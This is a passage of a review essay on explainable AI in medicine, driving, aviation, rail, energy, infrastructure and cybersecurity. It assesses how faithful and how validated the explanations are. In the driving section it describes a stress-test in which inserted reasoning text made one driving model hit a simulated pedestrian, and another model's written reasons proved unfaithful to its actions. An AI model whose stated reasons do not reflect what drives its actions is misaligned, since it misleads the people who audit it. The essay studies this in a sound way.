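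Such a heatmap can be most useful when it highlights the wrong region. Aravindkumar and colleagues recount several cases of networks that reached correct answers through shortcuts, which can fail at another hospital. Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia identified particular hospitals by the metal tokens in their X-rays, then used the hospital to estimate how likely the disease was. DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 models relied on text labels and left-right markers.

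Researchers have to look for such shortcuts systematically, but many only show a few pictures. Ferdous and colleagues, for example, trained a COVID-19 classifier on 21,000 chest X-rays merged from four public collections. Merging is risky if the collections contain different proportions of COVID-19 cases, because a network can then do well by recognising which collection an image came from. Ferdous and colleagues produced heatmaps, but Aravindkumar and colleagues found no measure of the heatmaps' quality.

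### From a patient's record to a bar chart

Risk prediction models take a list of values for each patient as input. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* used ensembles of decision trees to predict both outcomes for intensive care patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. SHAP then assigned each input a share of the prediction. The researchers also built a web application, which they describe as an educational prototype. They did not connect it to live hospital records or test how clinicians understood the SHAP output.

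*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular clinicians who saw SHAP charts, which used a coloured bar to show each input's contribution to the prediction. The clinicians mostly liked the layout because they could read it quickly. One was reassured to find NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top. But several found the axis labels and units unclear at first, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was.

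Participants also asked for normal ranges, which a SHAP chart does not supply, so the doctor still has to know whether a value is abnormal. The reassurance about NT-proBNP is weak evidence, because a chart can match a cardiologist's expectations without being faithful to the model.

### The missing tests

Four kinds of evidence that would make these systems more credible are uncommon: measurements of whether the explanations are faithful, evaluation by clinicians, external validation (a test on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital) and prospective testing on new patients. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for 75 studies of intensive care patients with sepsis. The table shows these alongside figures from the broader reviews.

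| Review | Faithfulness measured | Clinicians involved | External validation | Prospective testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues (62 studies) | 16 (26%) | 18 (29%) | 9 (15%) | 3 (5%) |
| Aravindkumar and colleagues (36) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not given |
| Mazza and colleagues (75) | Not given | Not given | 27 (36%) | 3 (4%) |

The definitions vary. The nine studies in the first row were tested on a second dataset or at a second site. The three in that row are pilot installations in clinical dashboards or record systems, and may not have measured any effect on patients. The zeros in the second row mean that none of the 36 studies had a formal clinician evaluation or a systematic check of faithfulness, though five mentioned some kind of feedback or evaluation.

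Clinicians' involvement can also be very limited. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP charts on seven questionnaire items. They generally found the charts understandable, but the researchers warn against treating this as evidence of clinical benefit. Controlled experiments are needed to test whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

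Reviews of single diseases and specialties found the same gaps. For cancer, *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites Mohamed and colleagues' review of 69 studies, of which 83% excluded clinicians and 87% did not rigorously assess their explanations. Of the 61 dental imaging studies that Al-Hammad and colleagues list, 27 evaluated their explanations only qualitatively and 12 used expert review. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no study that had fully validated its explanations with clinicians. Two kidney studies compared a model with clinicians or expert judgement, but neither used an explanation method.

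Explanations are now so common in some fields that these gaps are easy to miss. Mazza and colleagues found them in 64 of their 75 sepsis studies (85%), yet judged 45 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of weaknesses in the analysis. In contrast, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanation methods in only 40 of 213 studies (19%). Reviews that search for "explainable AI" cannot show this difference, because every paper they include has an explanation. The sepsis figures suggest that an explanation is a poor sign that a model is mature. Researchers can add SHAP to a finished model with existing software, but a prospective study needs a hospital, new patients and months of work.

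*Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data*, by Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar, compared 14 earlier reviews, which covered between 24 and 198 papers each. Many of these reviews did not formally assess the quality of the studies they included or register a protocol in advance. Roychowdhury and colleagues considered only a few robust, including the review of 137 articles by Islam and colleagues.

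### A meta-analysis without pooled effects

Abbas and colleagues call their paper a meta-analysis, but they mainly counted how many studies used each method or carried out each kind of test. A meta-analysis usually combines measured effects, such as the change in doctors' accuracy when they see an explanatory heatmap, into one weighted average. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge in their methods and limitations that they did not pool effect sizes because the tasks, data and outcomes differed too much.

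They report that clinicians' trust scores were 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies that combined strong predictive performance with highly faithful explanations than in studies that did not evaluate explanations quantitatively. This compares different systems, users and questionnaires, and by one of their counts only nine studies collected ratings of trust or agreement. The difference could come from the models' accuracy or the choice of questions, so it does not show that faithful explanations increase trust.

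The survey also found that 87% of the studies claimed better interpretability. Only 26 of the 62 (42%) used any quantitative measure of it, which means many of those claims rest on the researchers' own impressions.

### Systems that write out their reasons

Newer medical systems often produce written explanations. *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Collaco, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed agentic systems, which plan a task, divide it into steps and use other software without human direction at each step. Among 1,102 records, the review found nine systems with an explicit explanation mechanism. All nine produced written reasoning, and eight also drew on outside material such as clinical guidelines, research papers or similar cases.

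CBM-RAG, a prototype for chest X-rays, combines written reasoning with older methods. It identifies clinical concepts in the image and uses them to classify the disease. Separate agents handle pneumonia, COVID-19 and normal lungs, drawing on retrieved guidelines, and another agent writes the report. The reader gets the concepts with their contribution scores, a heatmap and the report. Only one other system, ADAM-1, included feature attribution. The remaining seven relied on written reasoning and, in most cases, retrieved evidence.

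Collaco and colleagues list benefits for performance, interpretability and trust. The measured benefits mostly concern performance:

| System and task | Measured | Asserted without a reported measurement |
|---|---|---|
| ENTAgents: questions on ear, nose and throat medicine | Accuracy gains, for example 11.3% | Clearer reasoning, greater transparency |
| DSM5AgentFlow: mental health diagnosis | F1 score of up to 77% | Transparent and auditable assessments |
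| ADAM-1: detection of Alzheimer's disease | Higher and steadier F1 than a tree-based model | Decisions that are easier to trace |
| DrugAgent: which proteins a drug acts on | F1 45% better than a version without reasoning | Greater transparency and reliability |
| CASSIA: identification of cell types | Accuracy gains of 12–41% | Transparent and auditable reasoning |

The F1 score combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. None of these figures measures an explanation. The comparisons also changed the whole workflow, so they cannot separate the effect of the written reasons from that of retrieval or repeated checking. Collaco and colleagues also report fewer invented statements for CBM-RAG, a radiology system, and more clinician trust and better error detection for EMAI, which summarises radiology reports, but they give no figures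 for either system. They reported all the outcomes as the developers described them, without verifying them.

No system had been used prospectively in clinical practice, and none specified how a clinician would supervise it or intervene. The search ended in November 2025, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what current language models can do. Better models would not by themselves supply the missing evidence about explanations.

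Citations do not guarantee that written reasons are faithful, because a system may retrieve a guideline and quote it correctly without using it to reach its recommendation. Collaco and colleagues recommend checking whether cited evidence contributes to the decision. One way would be to remove the cited passage, or replace it with one that recommends something else, and run the system again. If the recommendation never changes, the citation probably had little influence on it.

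Another useful test is to change the form of the input. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues gave language models findings from thyroid ultrasound scans, either in words or encoded as numbers. The results were often inconsistent between the two versions. If the format can change a model's answer, a rationale that mentions only the medical findings is incomplete, even if clinicians rate its reasoning highly.

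Some developers avoid the problem by limiting what the language model does. In a nutrition system by Dindukurthi and colleagues, which Stan and colleagues also describe, a graph of diseases, nutrients and foods determines the recommendations, and the language model only puts them into sentences. A reader can then check the text against the graph. Controlled tests supported the design, but experts and clinicians have not yet validated it.

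## What surveys of road, air, rail and sea transport have found

As in medicine, the choice of explanation method in driving mostly depends on the type of data. Self-driving cars rely heavily on cameras, so most explanations of their decisions highlight parts of an image or traffic scene. Driving has the largest literature on explanation of any form of transport. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) searched Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore in September 2023 for papers on explanation in driving that also mentioned safety or trust. They kept only papers that proposed something concrete, such as an algorithm, which left 84.

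Most automated driving systems have three parts. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, planning predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end system replaces perception and planning with one neural network, which makes it harder to trace an error to its source.

### Five uses of explanation in driving

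Kuznietsov and colleagues sorted the papers by the purpose of the explanation method. The counts below come from the review's lists, which add up to 85, though its stated total is 84.

| Use | Papers | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary explanation | 35 | The driving network produces extra information, such as a heatmap, along with its decision |
| Interpretable design | 22 | People can read the driving model itself |
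| Monitoring | 13 | A readable model checks the decisions while the car drives |
| Surrogate model | 10 | A readable model imitates the black box |
| Validation | 5 | A readable model generates dangerous situations for testing |

A traffic sign classifier by Chaghazardi and colleagues is interpretable by design. It first extracts features people can name, such as colour and shape, and then learns a logical rule from them, for example that a red octagon is a stop sign. It was also more robust to deliberately altered images than competing methods. But someone has to choose the features, which is much harder for a busy junction than for a sign.

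Ponn and colleagues trained a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, as a surrogate for a camera system that detects objects. The forest predicted how well the system would detect an object from facts about the scene. They then used Shapley values to measure how much each fact affected the prediction. If rain scored highly, engineers would know to collect more images taken in rain. But the scores describe the forest, so they will mislead engineers if the forest predicts the camera system's failures poorly.

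The monitor that Hacker and colleagues designed for traffic signs uses heatmaps in an unusual way. It covers one part of the image at a time and records how the network's output changes, which gives a map $S(x)$ of the regions that mattered. It then compares this map with a stored one, $\bar S_c$, for the type of sign that the network reported:

$$d=\lVert S(x)-\bar S_c\rVert_2$$

A large distance $d$ suggests that the network recognised the sign for an odd reason, perhaps because of a sticker on it. Software can act on this explanation in time, unlike a person. But the monitor needs a lot of computation, because with a grid of 14 by 14 patches it has to run the network 196 more times for every sign. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that monitors can take too long or use resources that the main system needs.

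Auxiliary explanations are mainly useful to developers. Nowak and colleagues, for example, computed heatmaps for a network that locates charging equipment for buses. They used the heatmaps to find detections that were based on the wrong part of the image, and altered the training images to make the network more robust.

In validation, explainable methods can produce tests that people can read. Corso and Kochenderfer generate likely failures of a self-driving car and describe them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. For example, one description might be that a pedestrian steps out less than two seconds before the car reaches a parked van. Engineers can then test variations of it. Kuznietsov and colleagues think this use deserves more attention because rare situations are among the hardest to test.

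Feature attribution is as dominant in driving as in medicine. The review tabulates 80 papers, all but the five validation papers, and 47 of them use explanations that score or highlight parts of the input. Most of the 47 use heatmaps or attention weights, and the review mentions Grad-CAM for at least seven systems. SHAP ranks first in the cross-sector reviews, but that ranking is a poor guide to driving, where the tables list SHAP for only three systems and LIME for none.

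Kuznietsov and colleagues criticize the methods most common in their review. They describe heatmaps as fragile, warn that attention weights can look plausible but be wrong, and call the usual evaluation of auxiliary explanations cursory. Only seven of the 80 papers they tabulated included a user study. They also found little work on control or on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, although many of the best perception systems use lidar.

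### SafeX, a framework without a test

Because each method has weaknesses, Kuznietsov and colleagues propose a framework called SafeX that combines several. Its central component checks the output of perception, planning and control, and uses information from all three to answer users' questions. In one version, these three parts are black boxes. A second model, which recognises concepts that people have names for, checks whether the detector is right about pedestrians, and a decision tree checks the planned path. In the other version, the three parts are interpretable. For instance, the planner compares possible manoeuvres in a search tree that an engineer can inspect.

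SafeX exists only as a design. Kuznietsov and colleagues report no test of it, and the evidence for some of its components is narrow. For example, they suggest checking the planner with a decision tree by Schmidt and colleagues, who had evaluated it only on lane changes.

The argument for SafeX is that a fault has to get past several checks before it causes harm. How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail in the same situations. If $D$ means that the detector misses a pedestrian and $M$ that the monitor does, then

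$$P(D\cap M)=P(D)\,P(M\mid D)$$

Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the monitor misses 5%. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss 0.05% of pedestrians. But the monitor may use the same camera image, and fog can hide a person from both. If the monitor misses half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, together they will miss 0.5%, ten times as many. Engineers can't work this out from the accuracy of each part, so they would have to test the combined system.

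### What passengers, engineers and investigators need

A passenger wants to be told briefly why the car has stopped and whether to do anything. In some partly automated cars, the driver may do other things but must be ready to take over, so the explanation has to arrive within seconds. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes designs that use light, sound and text to tell people about a decision as the car makes it. A heatmap computed afterwards comes too late. Even a live one would be a poor choice because, as *Multimodal Framework for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out, people without technical training find heatmaps hard to interpret.

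According to *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025), most methods identify the mechanisms behind a car's action, but people want to know its purpose, such as letting a pedestrian cross. The paper's method infers a vehicle's intentions from a graph of how it behaved in recorded drives. The resulting explanations are easy to understand, but they are based only on the car's observed actions, so they may be sensible and still not match what the software computed.

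Safety engineers get much more from a heatmap computed after the event. They may have thousands of recorded scenes, so they can look for a pattern, change the training data and test the network again. It is much less clear that a heatmap can support a formal argument that the car is safe. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) uses safety standards to derive a rubric for deciding which explanations are admissible.

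A crash investigator has to reconstruct a single event. Atakishiyev and colleagues expect regulators to ask whether the car's decision caused the accident, and cite research on cases where it is unclear whether the person or the system was responsible. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian at night, and a heatmap shows that the network responded to the part of the image where the person was. The network may still have classified the person as a plastic bag, the planner may have predicted that the person would wait, or the brakes may have responded late. A timestamped log of each component's output would distinguish between these possibilities, but the heatmap would not. The investigator would also need the original image and the exact version of the network in the car to compute the heatmap.

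### Driving models that write out their reasons

A written reason could be useful to all of these people, and researchers now build driving models that produce one before they act. Kuznietsov and colleagues' review covers an earlier approach, in which Kim and colleagues trained a second network to describe what the car was doing and why, and aligned its attention with that of the network in control. In newer systems, called vision-language-action models, a single model takes in camera images, writes a chain of reasoning and produces a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model from NVIDIA. The developers used people and software to label examples of reasoning for training, and tested the model on a vehicle.

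*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 171 papers on reasoning in driving models, 130 of which proposed a method. Publication sped up after 2025, and methods that reason in language were the most common. Other models reason with predicted images of the road ahead or with hidden numerical states, and some models use traffic rules, past cases or other software.

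One reason for moving away from text is that words describe distance and motion poorly. Tang and colleagues point out that a bin and a stalled car are very different in language, but a car has to avoid both in the same way. Writing out the reasoning also takes longer. In a study of a model called OneVL, a version that did so took 6.58 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 90 metres. OneVL itself, which used a few hidden states instead, took 4.46 seconds and drove slightly better on the benchmark. But people cannot read hidden states directly, so some methods that suit driving better are worse as explanations.

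*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), another survey, credits these models with "clear advantages in interpretability". Tang and colleagues are more cautious because a separate part of the model may choose the path, in which case the model's written reasoning is only a rationalisation. They recommend changing the reasoning and checking whether the car's behaviour changes to match.

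In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with other text in a driving simulator and kept everything else the same. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text by the same procedure, which changed nothing.

What one of the models, ORION, wrote about speed was consistent with what it did in 74–100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance, but the text's effect on the car's path did not depend on its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it on an empty road. The distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds fell by 0.44 metres on average. It fell by 0.43 metres when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and by 0.85 metres when they replaced the text with the word "depicts" repeated. An investigator who read ORION's log would therefore learn almost nothing about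 what caused the car's actions, even though the reasons in the log fitted them.

Alpamayo v1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, did respond to the meaning of inserted text. When the text described a car ahead on an empty road, the model slowed down and travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. When a pedestrian was near the kerb and the text stated that the road was clear, the model hit the pedestrian in all four trials. Without the text, it always stopped. The same text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

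Written reasoning that affects how a car drives can therefore also cause it to hit someone. The effects are probably smaller on real roads, because NVIDIA trained the model on real driving data, and the unfamiliar look of the simulator may have made it depend more on the text. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to judge written reasoning by how well it matches what the car does, a measure on which ORION often did better than Alpamayo v1.5.

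### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers make the final decision, so an explanation can reach them in time to affect it. In *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and eXplainable AI* (2022), Degas, Islam and colleagues analysed 257 papers on air traffic management from 2010 to 2021 and found that very few tried to explain their models. The exceptions used models to predict landing times, take-off times or the risk of incidents. Researchers often made such predictions with neural networks or collections of decision trees, which SHAP and LIME can explain.

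The survey found no work on explanation in collision avoidance and traffic planning, which are more important for safety. Researchers mostly treat these tasks as optimisation problems, in which a program searches for the best set of routes, or use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A list of influential inputs does little to help a controller understand why the program has turned one aircraft and not the other.

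One way to answer would be to rerun the program with the alternative imposed. Suppose it proposes turning flight A, which causes three minutes of total delay, and the best plan that turns flight B instead causes five. If the program was minimising delay, the controller has a usable reason for the proposal. Degas and colleagues call for explanations that let controllers ask "what if" questions like this. They also want systems to explain why a flight plan has to change, and to suggest a better action when the one being considered would cause trouble elsewhere.

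These were proposals, and *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* describes full operational use of AI in the field as still elusive. It adds that explanations are not always necessary. More recent work includes *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) and *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). The second comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK. The paper cites a 2026 study by Carvell and colleagues that tested AI agents with people in the loop, using a regulated assessment framework, which goes beyond testing on stored data but is not routine use.

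### Aircraft and drones

Reviews of AI on the flight deck treat explanation mainly as something for the future. In *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence*, Yiu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 175 studies and recommended explainable AI as a direction for future research. Of these studies, 93 concerned flight operations, 54 accidents, 25 air traffic control, and three both flight operations and air traffic control. The most common tasks were analysing accidents (31 studies), measuring the workload of pilots and controllers (23) and making landings safer (21). Studies of workload often applied machine learning to recordings of brain activity.

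In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) found a different mix of tasks in 70 articles. Predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to anticipate faults, made up 34%, whereas Yiu and colleagues had excluded maintenance. Flight management and operation made up 39%. Luettig and colleagues classified failure as hazardous for only three of the applications they found.

They also reported that commercial aircraft had no AI components in 2024, even in their entertainment systems. They attributed this to safety concerns and to certification standards that do not fit machine learning. So, at least until then, nobody could have studied how airline pilots use explanations from onboard AI in ordinary service.

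For drones, *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (2024) cites a brief review from 2023 and research on rule-based models for unmanned aircraft. Neither is a systematic review, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the techniques used in drones or judging how mature they are.

### Trains and ships

For railways, the evidence is about AI in general rather than explainable AI. Tang, De Donato and Bešinović (2022), in *A literature review of Artificial Intelligence applications in railway systems*, covered about 139 papers published between 2010 and 2020. Most of the research was on maintenance and inspection, while train control and traffic management received mild to moderate attention. They judged the field mostly to be at an early stage. In their abstract, they expect future work to combine AI with optimisation and to deal with uncertainty and cyberattacks,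 but they do not mention explanation. The review therefore shows what railways use AI for, but not which explanation methods suit train operation.

The reviews of other sectors do not fill this gap, and they leave a larger one for autonomous ships. Wiggerthale and Reich had no search term for trains or ships, and Kuznietsov and colleagues excluded papers that were not mainly about driving. Their results may not apply to ships. Ships navigate by radar and position reports from other vessels as well as by camera, so heatmaps of images may matter less. A large ship can also take minutes to turn or stop, which could give an operator on shore time to read an explanation and overrule the software. Finding out which methods researchers use for such decisions would require a separate search of the maritime literature.

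## What surveys of energy, civil structures and digital networks have found

In the 1980s and 1990s, power engineers used expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules and included a module that explained the reasoning behind each result. Deep learning later made models more accurate but much harder to interpret, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Interpretability for Stability Assessment of Modern Power Systems* (2026).

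Machlev, Heistrene and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques for energy and power systems*, reviewed newer ways of explaining AI models. They argued that experts struggle to trust or justify a model's recommendations in a field that demands high accountability. TalTech, one author's university in Estonia, lists standardisation, security and "incorrect confidence" among the remaining obstacles. The last is a danger because a plausible explanation can make a wrong prediction more convincing.

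Most of the research concerns three tasks. Stability assessment predicts whether the grid will keep running after a fault, forecasting estimates future demand, prices or wind and solar output, and fault diagnosis identifies a disturbance and its source. SHAP is prominent in all three. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) also lists SHAP's use for controlling solar installations and finding transmission lines at risk.

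SHAP suits grid data partly because, as with health records, the inputs are mostly named quantities, here such things as voltage and demand. Hamilton and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Using SHAP Values and Machine Learning to Understand Trends*, give further reasons. SHAP scores are in the units of the prediction, and engineers can combine the scores for single cases into an account of the whole model. LIME requires choosing a neighbourhood, which is hard to do well. Another common method shuffles one input at a time and measures how much accuracy falls, but does not show whether the input raised or lowered the prediction.

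### From a predicted instability to an action

When a short circuit occurs on a power line, nearby generators speed up because they can no longer deliver their power. If the breakers take too long to isolate the fault, the generators fall out of step with one another, which can lead to a blackout. The critical clearing time is the longest a fault can last without the generators falling out of step.

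Hamilton and Papadopoulos trained models to predict this clearing time for a standard test network with 39 junctions. They simulated 3,762 combinations of demand, conventional generation and wind power, with faults at 25 locations. Computing each clearing time by simulation took about 40 seconds. A neural network could estimate it in 0.2 seconds from 223 quantities known before the fault, which would give an operator time to act.

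| Model | Typical error (seconds) | Largest overestimate | Largest overestimate when the true limit was under 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.029 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Random forest | 0.023 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| XGBoost, another collection of trees | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Neural network | 0.011 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The case for a black box is stronger here than in the New York grid project Rudin described, where the algorithms performed almost equally well. The decision tree's typical error is small, but overestimating the limit by 0.14 seconds is dangerous when the true limit is below 0.3 seconds. But Hamilton and Papadopoulos did not try readable models more capable than the decision tree, so the comparison does not show that the task needs a black box.

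Suppose the average clearing time is 0.40 seconds and the model predicts 0.18 seconds for the current state of the grid. The breakers need 0.20 seconds, so a fault would cause instability. SHAP might attribute −0.12 seconds to the high output of generator A, −0.07 to the share of wind power, −0.05 to the flow on one line and +0.02 to everything else. An operator would see the explanation in this form.

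As with the lactate score in the sepsis example, the −0.12 does not show what changing that input would achieve. If generator A produces less, another plant has to produce more to meet the same demand, which changes the flows and voltages across the network. If that plant is badly placed, the clearing time could become even shorter.

The operator needs a search over actions that are actually available. Let $A$ be the set of those actions, $c(a)$ the cost of action $a$, and $x(a)$ the state of the whole grid after software has recalculated the flows. If $f$ predicts the shortest clearing time anywhere on the network and $t$ is the time the breakers need plus a safety margin, the search is

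$$\min_{a\in A} c(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\bigl(x(a)\bigr)\ge t$$

The resulting counterfactual explanation contains only changes the operator can make. Hamilton and Papadopoulos trained a model for the shortest clearing time. It could assess 20 actions in about 4 seconds, at 0.2 seconds each, while simulating all 20 at 25 locations would take more than five hours on the same computer. The operator could then simulate only the action the model rates best, which would take about 17 minutes. SHAP could still help the operator choose which generators to try first.

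For longer-term planning, Hamilton and Papadopoulos propose a way to estimate how one controllable quantity affects different parts of the grid. They calculate its covariance with its own SHAP scores at each location $n$:

$$C_n=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{s=1}^{N}(a_s-\bar a)(\phi_{s,n}-\bar\phi_n)$$

Here $a_s$ is the quantity's value in scenario $s$, $\phi_{s,n}$ is its SHAP score in that scenario, and the bars denote averages over the $N$ scenarios. A positive result means higher values tend to go with a longer clearing time at that location. But a quantity that lengthens the clearing time up to a point and then shortens it could give a result close to zero.

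Real grids rarely become unstable, so most stability models learn from simulated failures. Some researchers use a second neural network to generate more unstable cases. A SHAP score from such a model may describe the simulator accurately but still be wrong about the grid. *Artificial Intelligence and Interpretability for Stability Assessment of Modern Power Systems* concludes that engineering use is still developing. Five of its authors work for a research institute of State Grid, the Chinese grid company, so this assessment comes partly from within the industry.

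### Forecasts of demand, prices and wind

*A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (2025) covers 50 studies, of which 62% used post-hoc methods, chiefly SHAP. The purpose of the explanations depended on what was being forecast. Explanations of demand forecasts were often meant for a particular user. One system shows households which appliances will contribute most to their consumption.

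Electricity prices are volatile, so traders need to know when to distrust a forecast. One method compares the SHAP scores for a single forecast with the model's usual behaviour and turns the result into a trust score. The review describes it as highly effective at finding unreliable forecasts when market conditions change. A low score is only a warning, though, because the model may have correctly identified an unusual cause of an unusual price.

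For wind and solar power, researchers mainly wanted to check that a model agreed with physics. One framework scores wind turbine models for "physical reasonableness". This would help an engineer reject a model that predicts well on past data but has learned an implausible relationship between wind speed and power output.

Interpretable models do better in forecasting than the decision tree did in stability assessment. Some forecasting models learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results, so a reader can see the effect of temperature or time of day directly, without a separate computation. The review found that modern interpretable models could compete with black boxes on accuracy. In one study, explanations from a model of this kind stayed consistent across forecast horizons in more than 99% of cases.

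Fewer than 15% of the studies gave evidence that their explanations were robust, and only 23% reported how much computation was required. The exact figures need some caution, partly because one person screened all the papers. The review's stated total is also 50 studies, but 155 full texts minus 104 exclusions leaves 51, and 23% of 50 is not a whole number.

Newer work tries to improve SHAP, because many versions average over unrealistic combinations of inputs, such as a heatwave with a winter level of demand. According to AlphaGalileo's *Explainable AI for Energy Systems*, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology withheld inputs while training a model called SHAPformer, which let them measure an input's influence by leaving it out.

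### Four gaps in fault diagnosis

*Explainable AI for harmonic fingerprinting and voltage sag diagnosis* (Jopri, Sutikno and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on two kinds of electrical disturbance. Harmonics are distortions in the regular wave of alternating current, which car chargers and solar inverters can cause. A voltage sag is a brief drop in voltage. Jopri and colleagues say they reviewed 108 studies, but their whole reference list has 108 entries, including earlier reviews and work from other branches of engineering. Probably far fewer of the studies are about explaining these disturbances.

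In a typical system, a neural network classifies a disturbance from measurements of voltage and current, and SHAP or LIME lists the features that influenced the result. Jopri and colleagues found four gaps between this research and its use on real grids.

The first problem is data. Researchers have few measurements from real grids, and serious voltage sags are rare. Labels are also unreliable because several devices may distort the current at once, making it hard to tell which one was responsible. A model trained on wrong labels can still produce convincing explanations.

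The second is computation. Protection equipment often has to respond to a sag within 3 to 10 cycles, or 60 to 200 milliseconds on a 50-hertz grid, and SHAP or LIME may take longer. Jopri and colleagues recommend specialised hardware and methods that need less computation. But engineers can't read an explanation in 200 milliseconds and would have to read it afterwards, so faster methods would help only if software acted on the explanation, as in the traffic sign monitor that Hacker and colleagues designed.

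The gap between explanations and physics is harder to close. A model may attribute a disturbance to the voltage at one junction when the source is an inverter far away. The explanation may also stop being valid when operators reconfigure the network. One response is to penalise a model during training when its predictions violate the laws of electric circuits. A simple version is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}+\lambda\,\lVert I-YV\rVert^2$$

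where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ is the usual prediction error, $V$ and $I$ are the predicted voltages and the currents entering the network, $Y$ describes how the lines connect, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This makes impossible predictions less likely, but it does not turn a SHAP score into a cause. Voltages at neighbouring junctions rise and fall together, so SHAP could still give the credit to the wrong one.

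The fourth gap is trust. Engineers have no accepted standard for a useful explanation, and a SHAP score means little to an operator who cannot connect it to a source or an action. Operators may also accept a plausible but wrong explanation, or reject a correct one because it looks unfamiliar.

### Railways, bridges, roads and tunnels

Research on maintaining transport infrastructure uses more varied data, including vibration and strain measurements, inspection photographs, weather records and maintenance logs. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* (Hu, Atta and colleagues, 2026) reviews work published from 2015 to March 2025. It describes typical applications but does not count how often researchers used each technique.

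| Technique | Railways | Bridges | Tunnels and roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Main signs of a fault | Damage from the environment | Not given |
| LIME | Defects predicted from sensor data | Failures related to load | Not given |
| Grad-CAM | Not given | Cracks in images | Anomalies in tunnels |
| Integrated gradients | Effects of load and wear | Not given | Causes of road surface damage |

Hu and colleagues also demonstrate several methods on photographs of rail fasteners, the parts that hold a rail in place. They took the photographs at a test track on a university campus in China. Grad-CAM marked defects and worn areas, while other methods, including integrated gradients, traced the network's output back to individual pixels. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $x'$, often completely black, and changes it gradually into the real image $x$. The score for pixel $i$ is

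$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+u(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,du$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $u$ runs from the baseline to the real image. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for this task. If the baseline is black, then $x_i-x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, and a black crack gets no score even if the network relied on it.

This is only a demonstration, although Hu and colleagues call it a real-world case. They do not report how many photographs they used, how accurate the network was or any measure of whether the explanations were faithful. They also did not test whether the images helped a track inspector find a loose or broken fastener.

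The review's selection numbers are also inconsistent. Hu and colleagues examined 301 full texts and excluded 174, of which 138 were not about civil or transport infrastructure and 36 were not about its management or maintenance. That leaves 127 studies, but they report 163, which is 301 minus 138, so they apparently did not subtract the 36. If so, more than a fifth of the included studies did not meet the review's own criteria.

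The reference list cannot resolve the question, because it has only 157 entries, many of them unrelated to infrastructure. The review's source for its three kinds of evaluation is about COVID-19 and education in Nigeria. The review is still useful as a description of the field's problems, but its claims about how common they are are not reliable.

Most of those problems resemble the ones in power systems. Researchers usually ask engineers whether an explanation looks sensible and rarely measure whether it reduces errors or saves time. Many methods explain one type of data at a time, but a bridge engineer may need to combine a vibration reading with traffic and weather records. Explanations may also fail in bad weather. For example, Hu and colleagues describe a rail defect detector that was trained on images taken in normal conditions and may highlight the wrong features in heavy snow.

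### Justifying intrusion alerts

Digital networks had the second-largest share of papers in Wiggerthale and Reich's review, and much of that work concerns attacks. *Explainability and interpretability of artificial intelligence use in cybersecurity* (2025) analysed 67 papers selected from 565. It describes explanations as a way for security analysts to understand threats and decide which to handle first.

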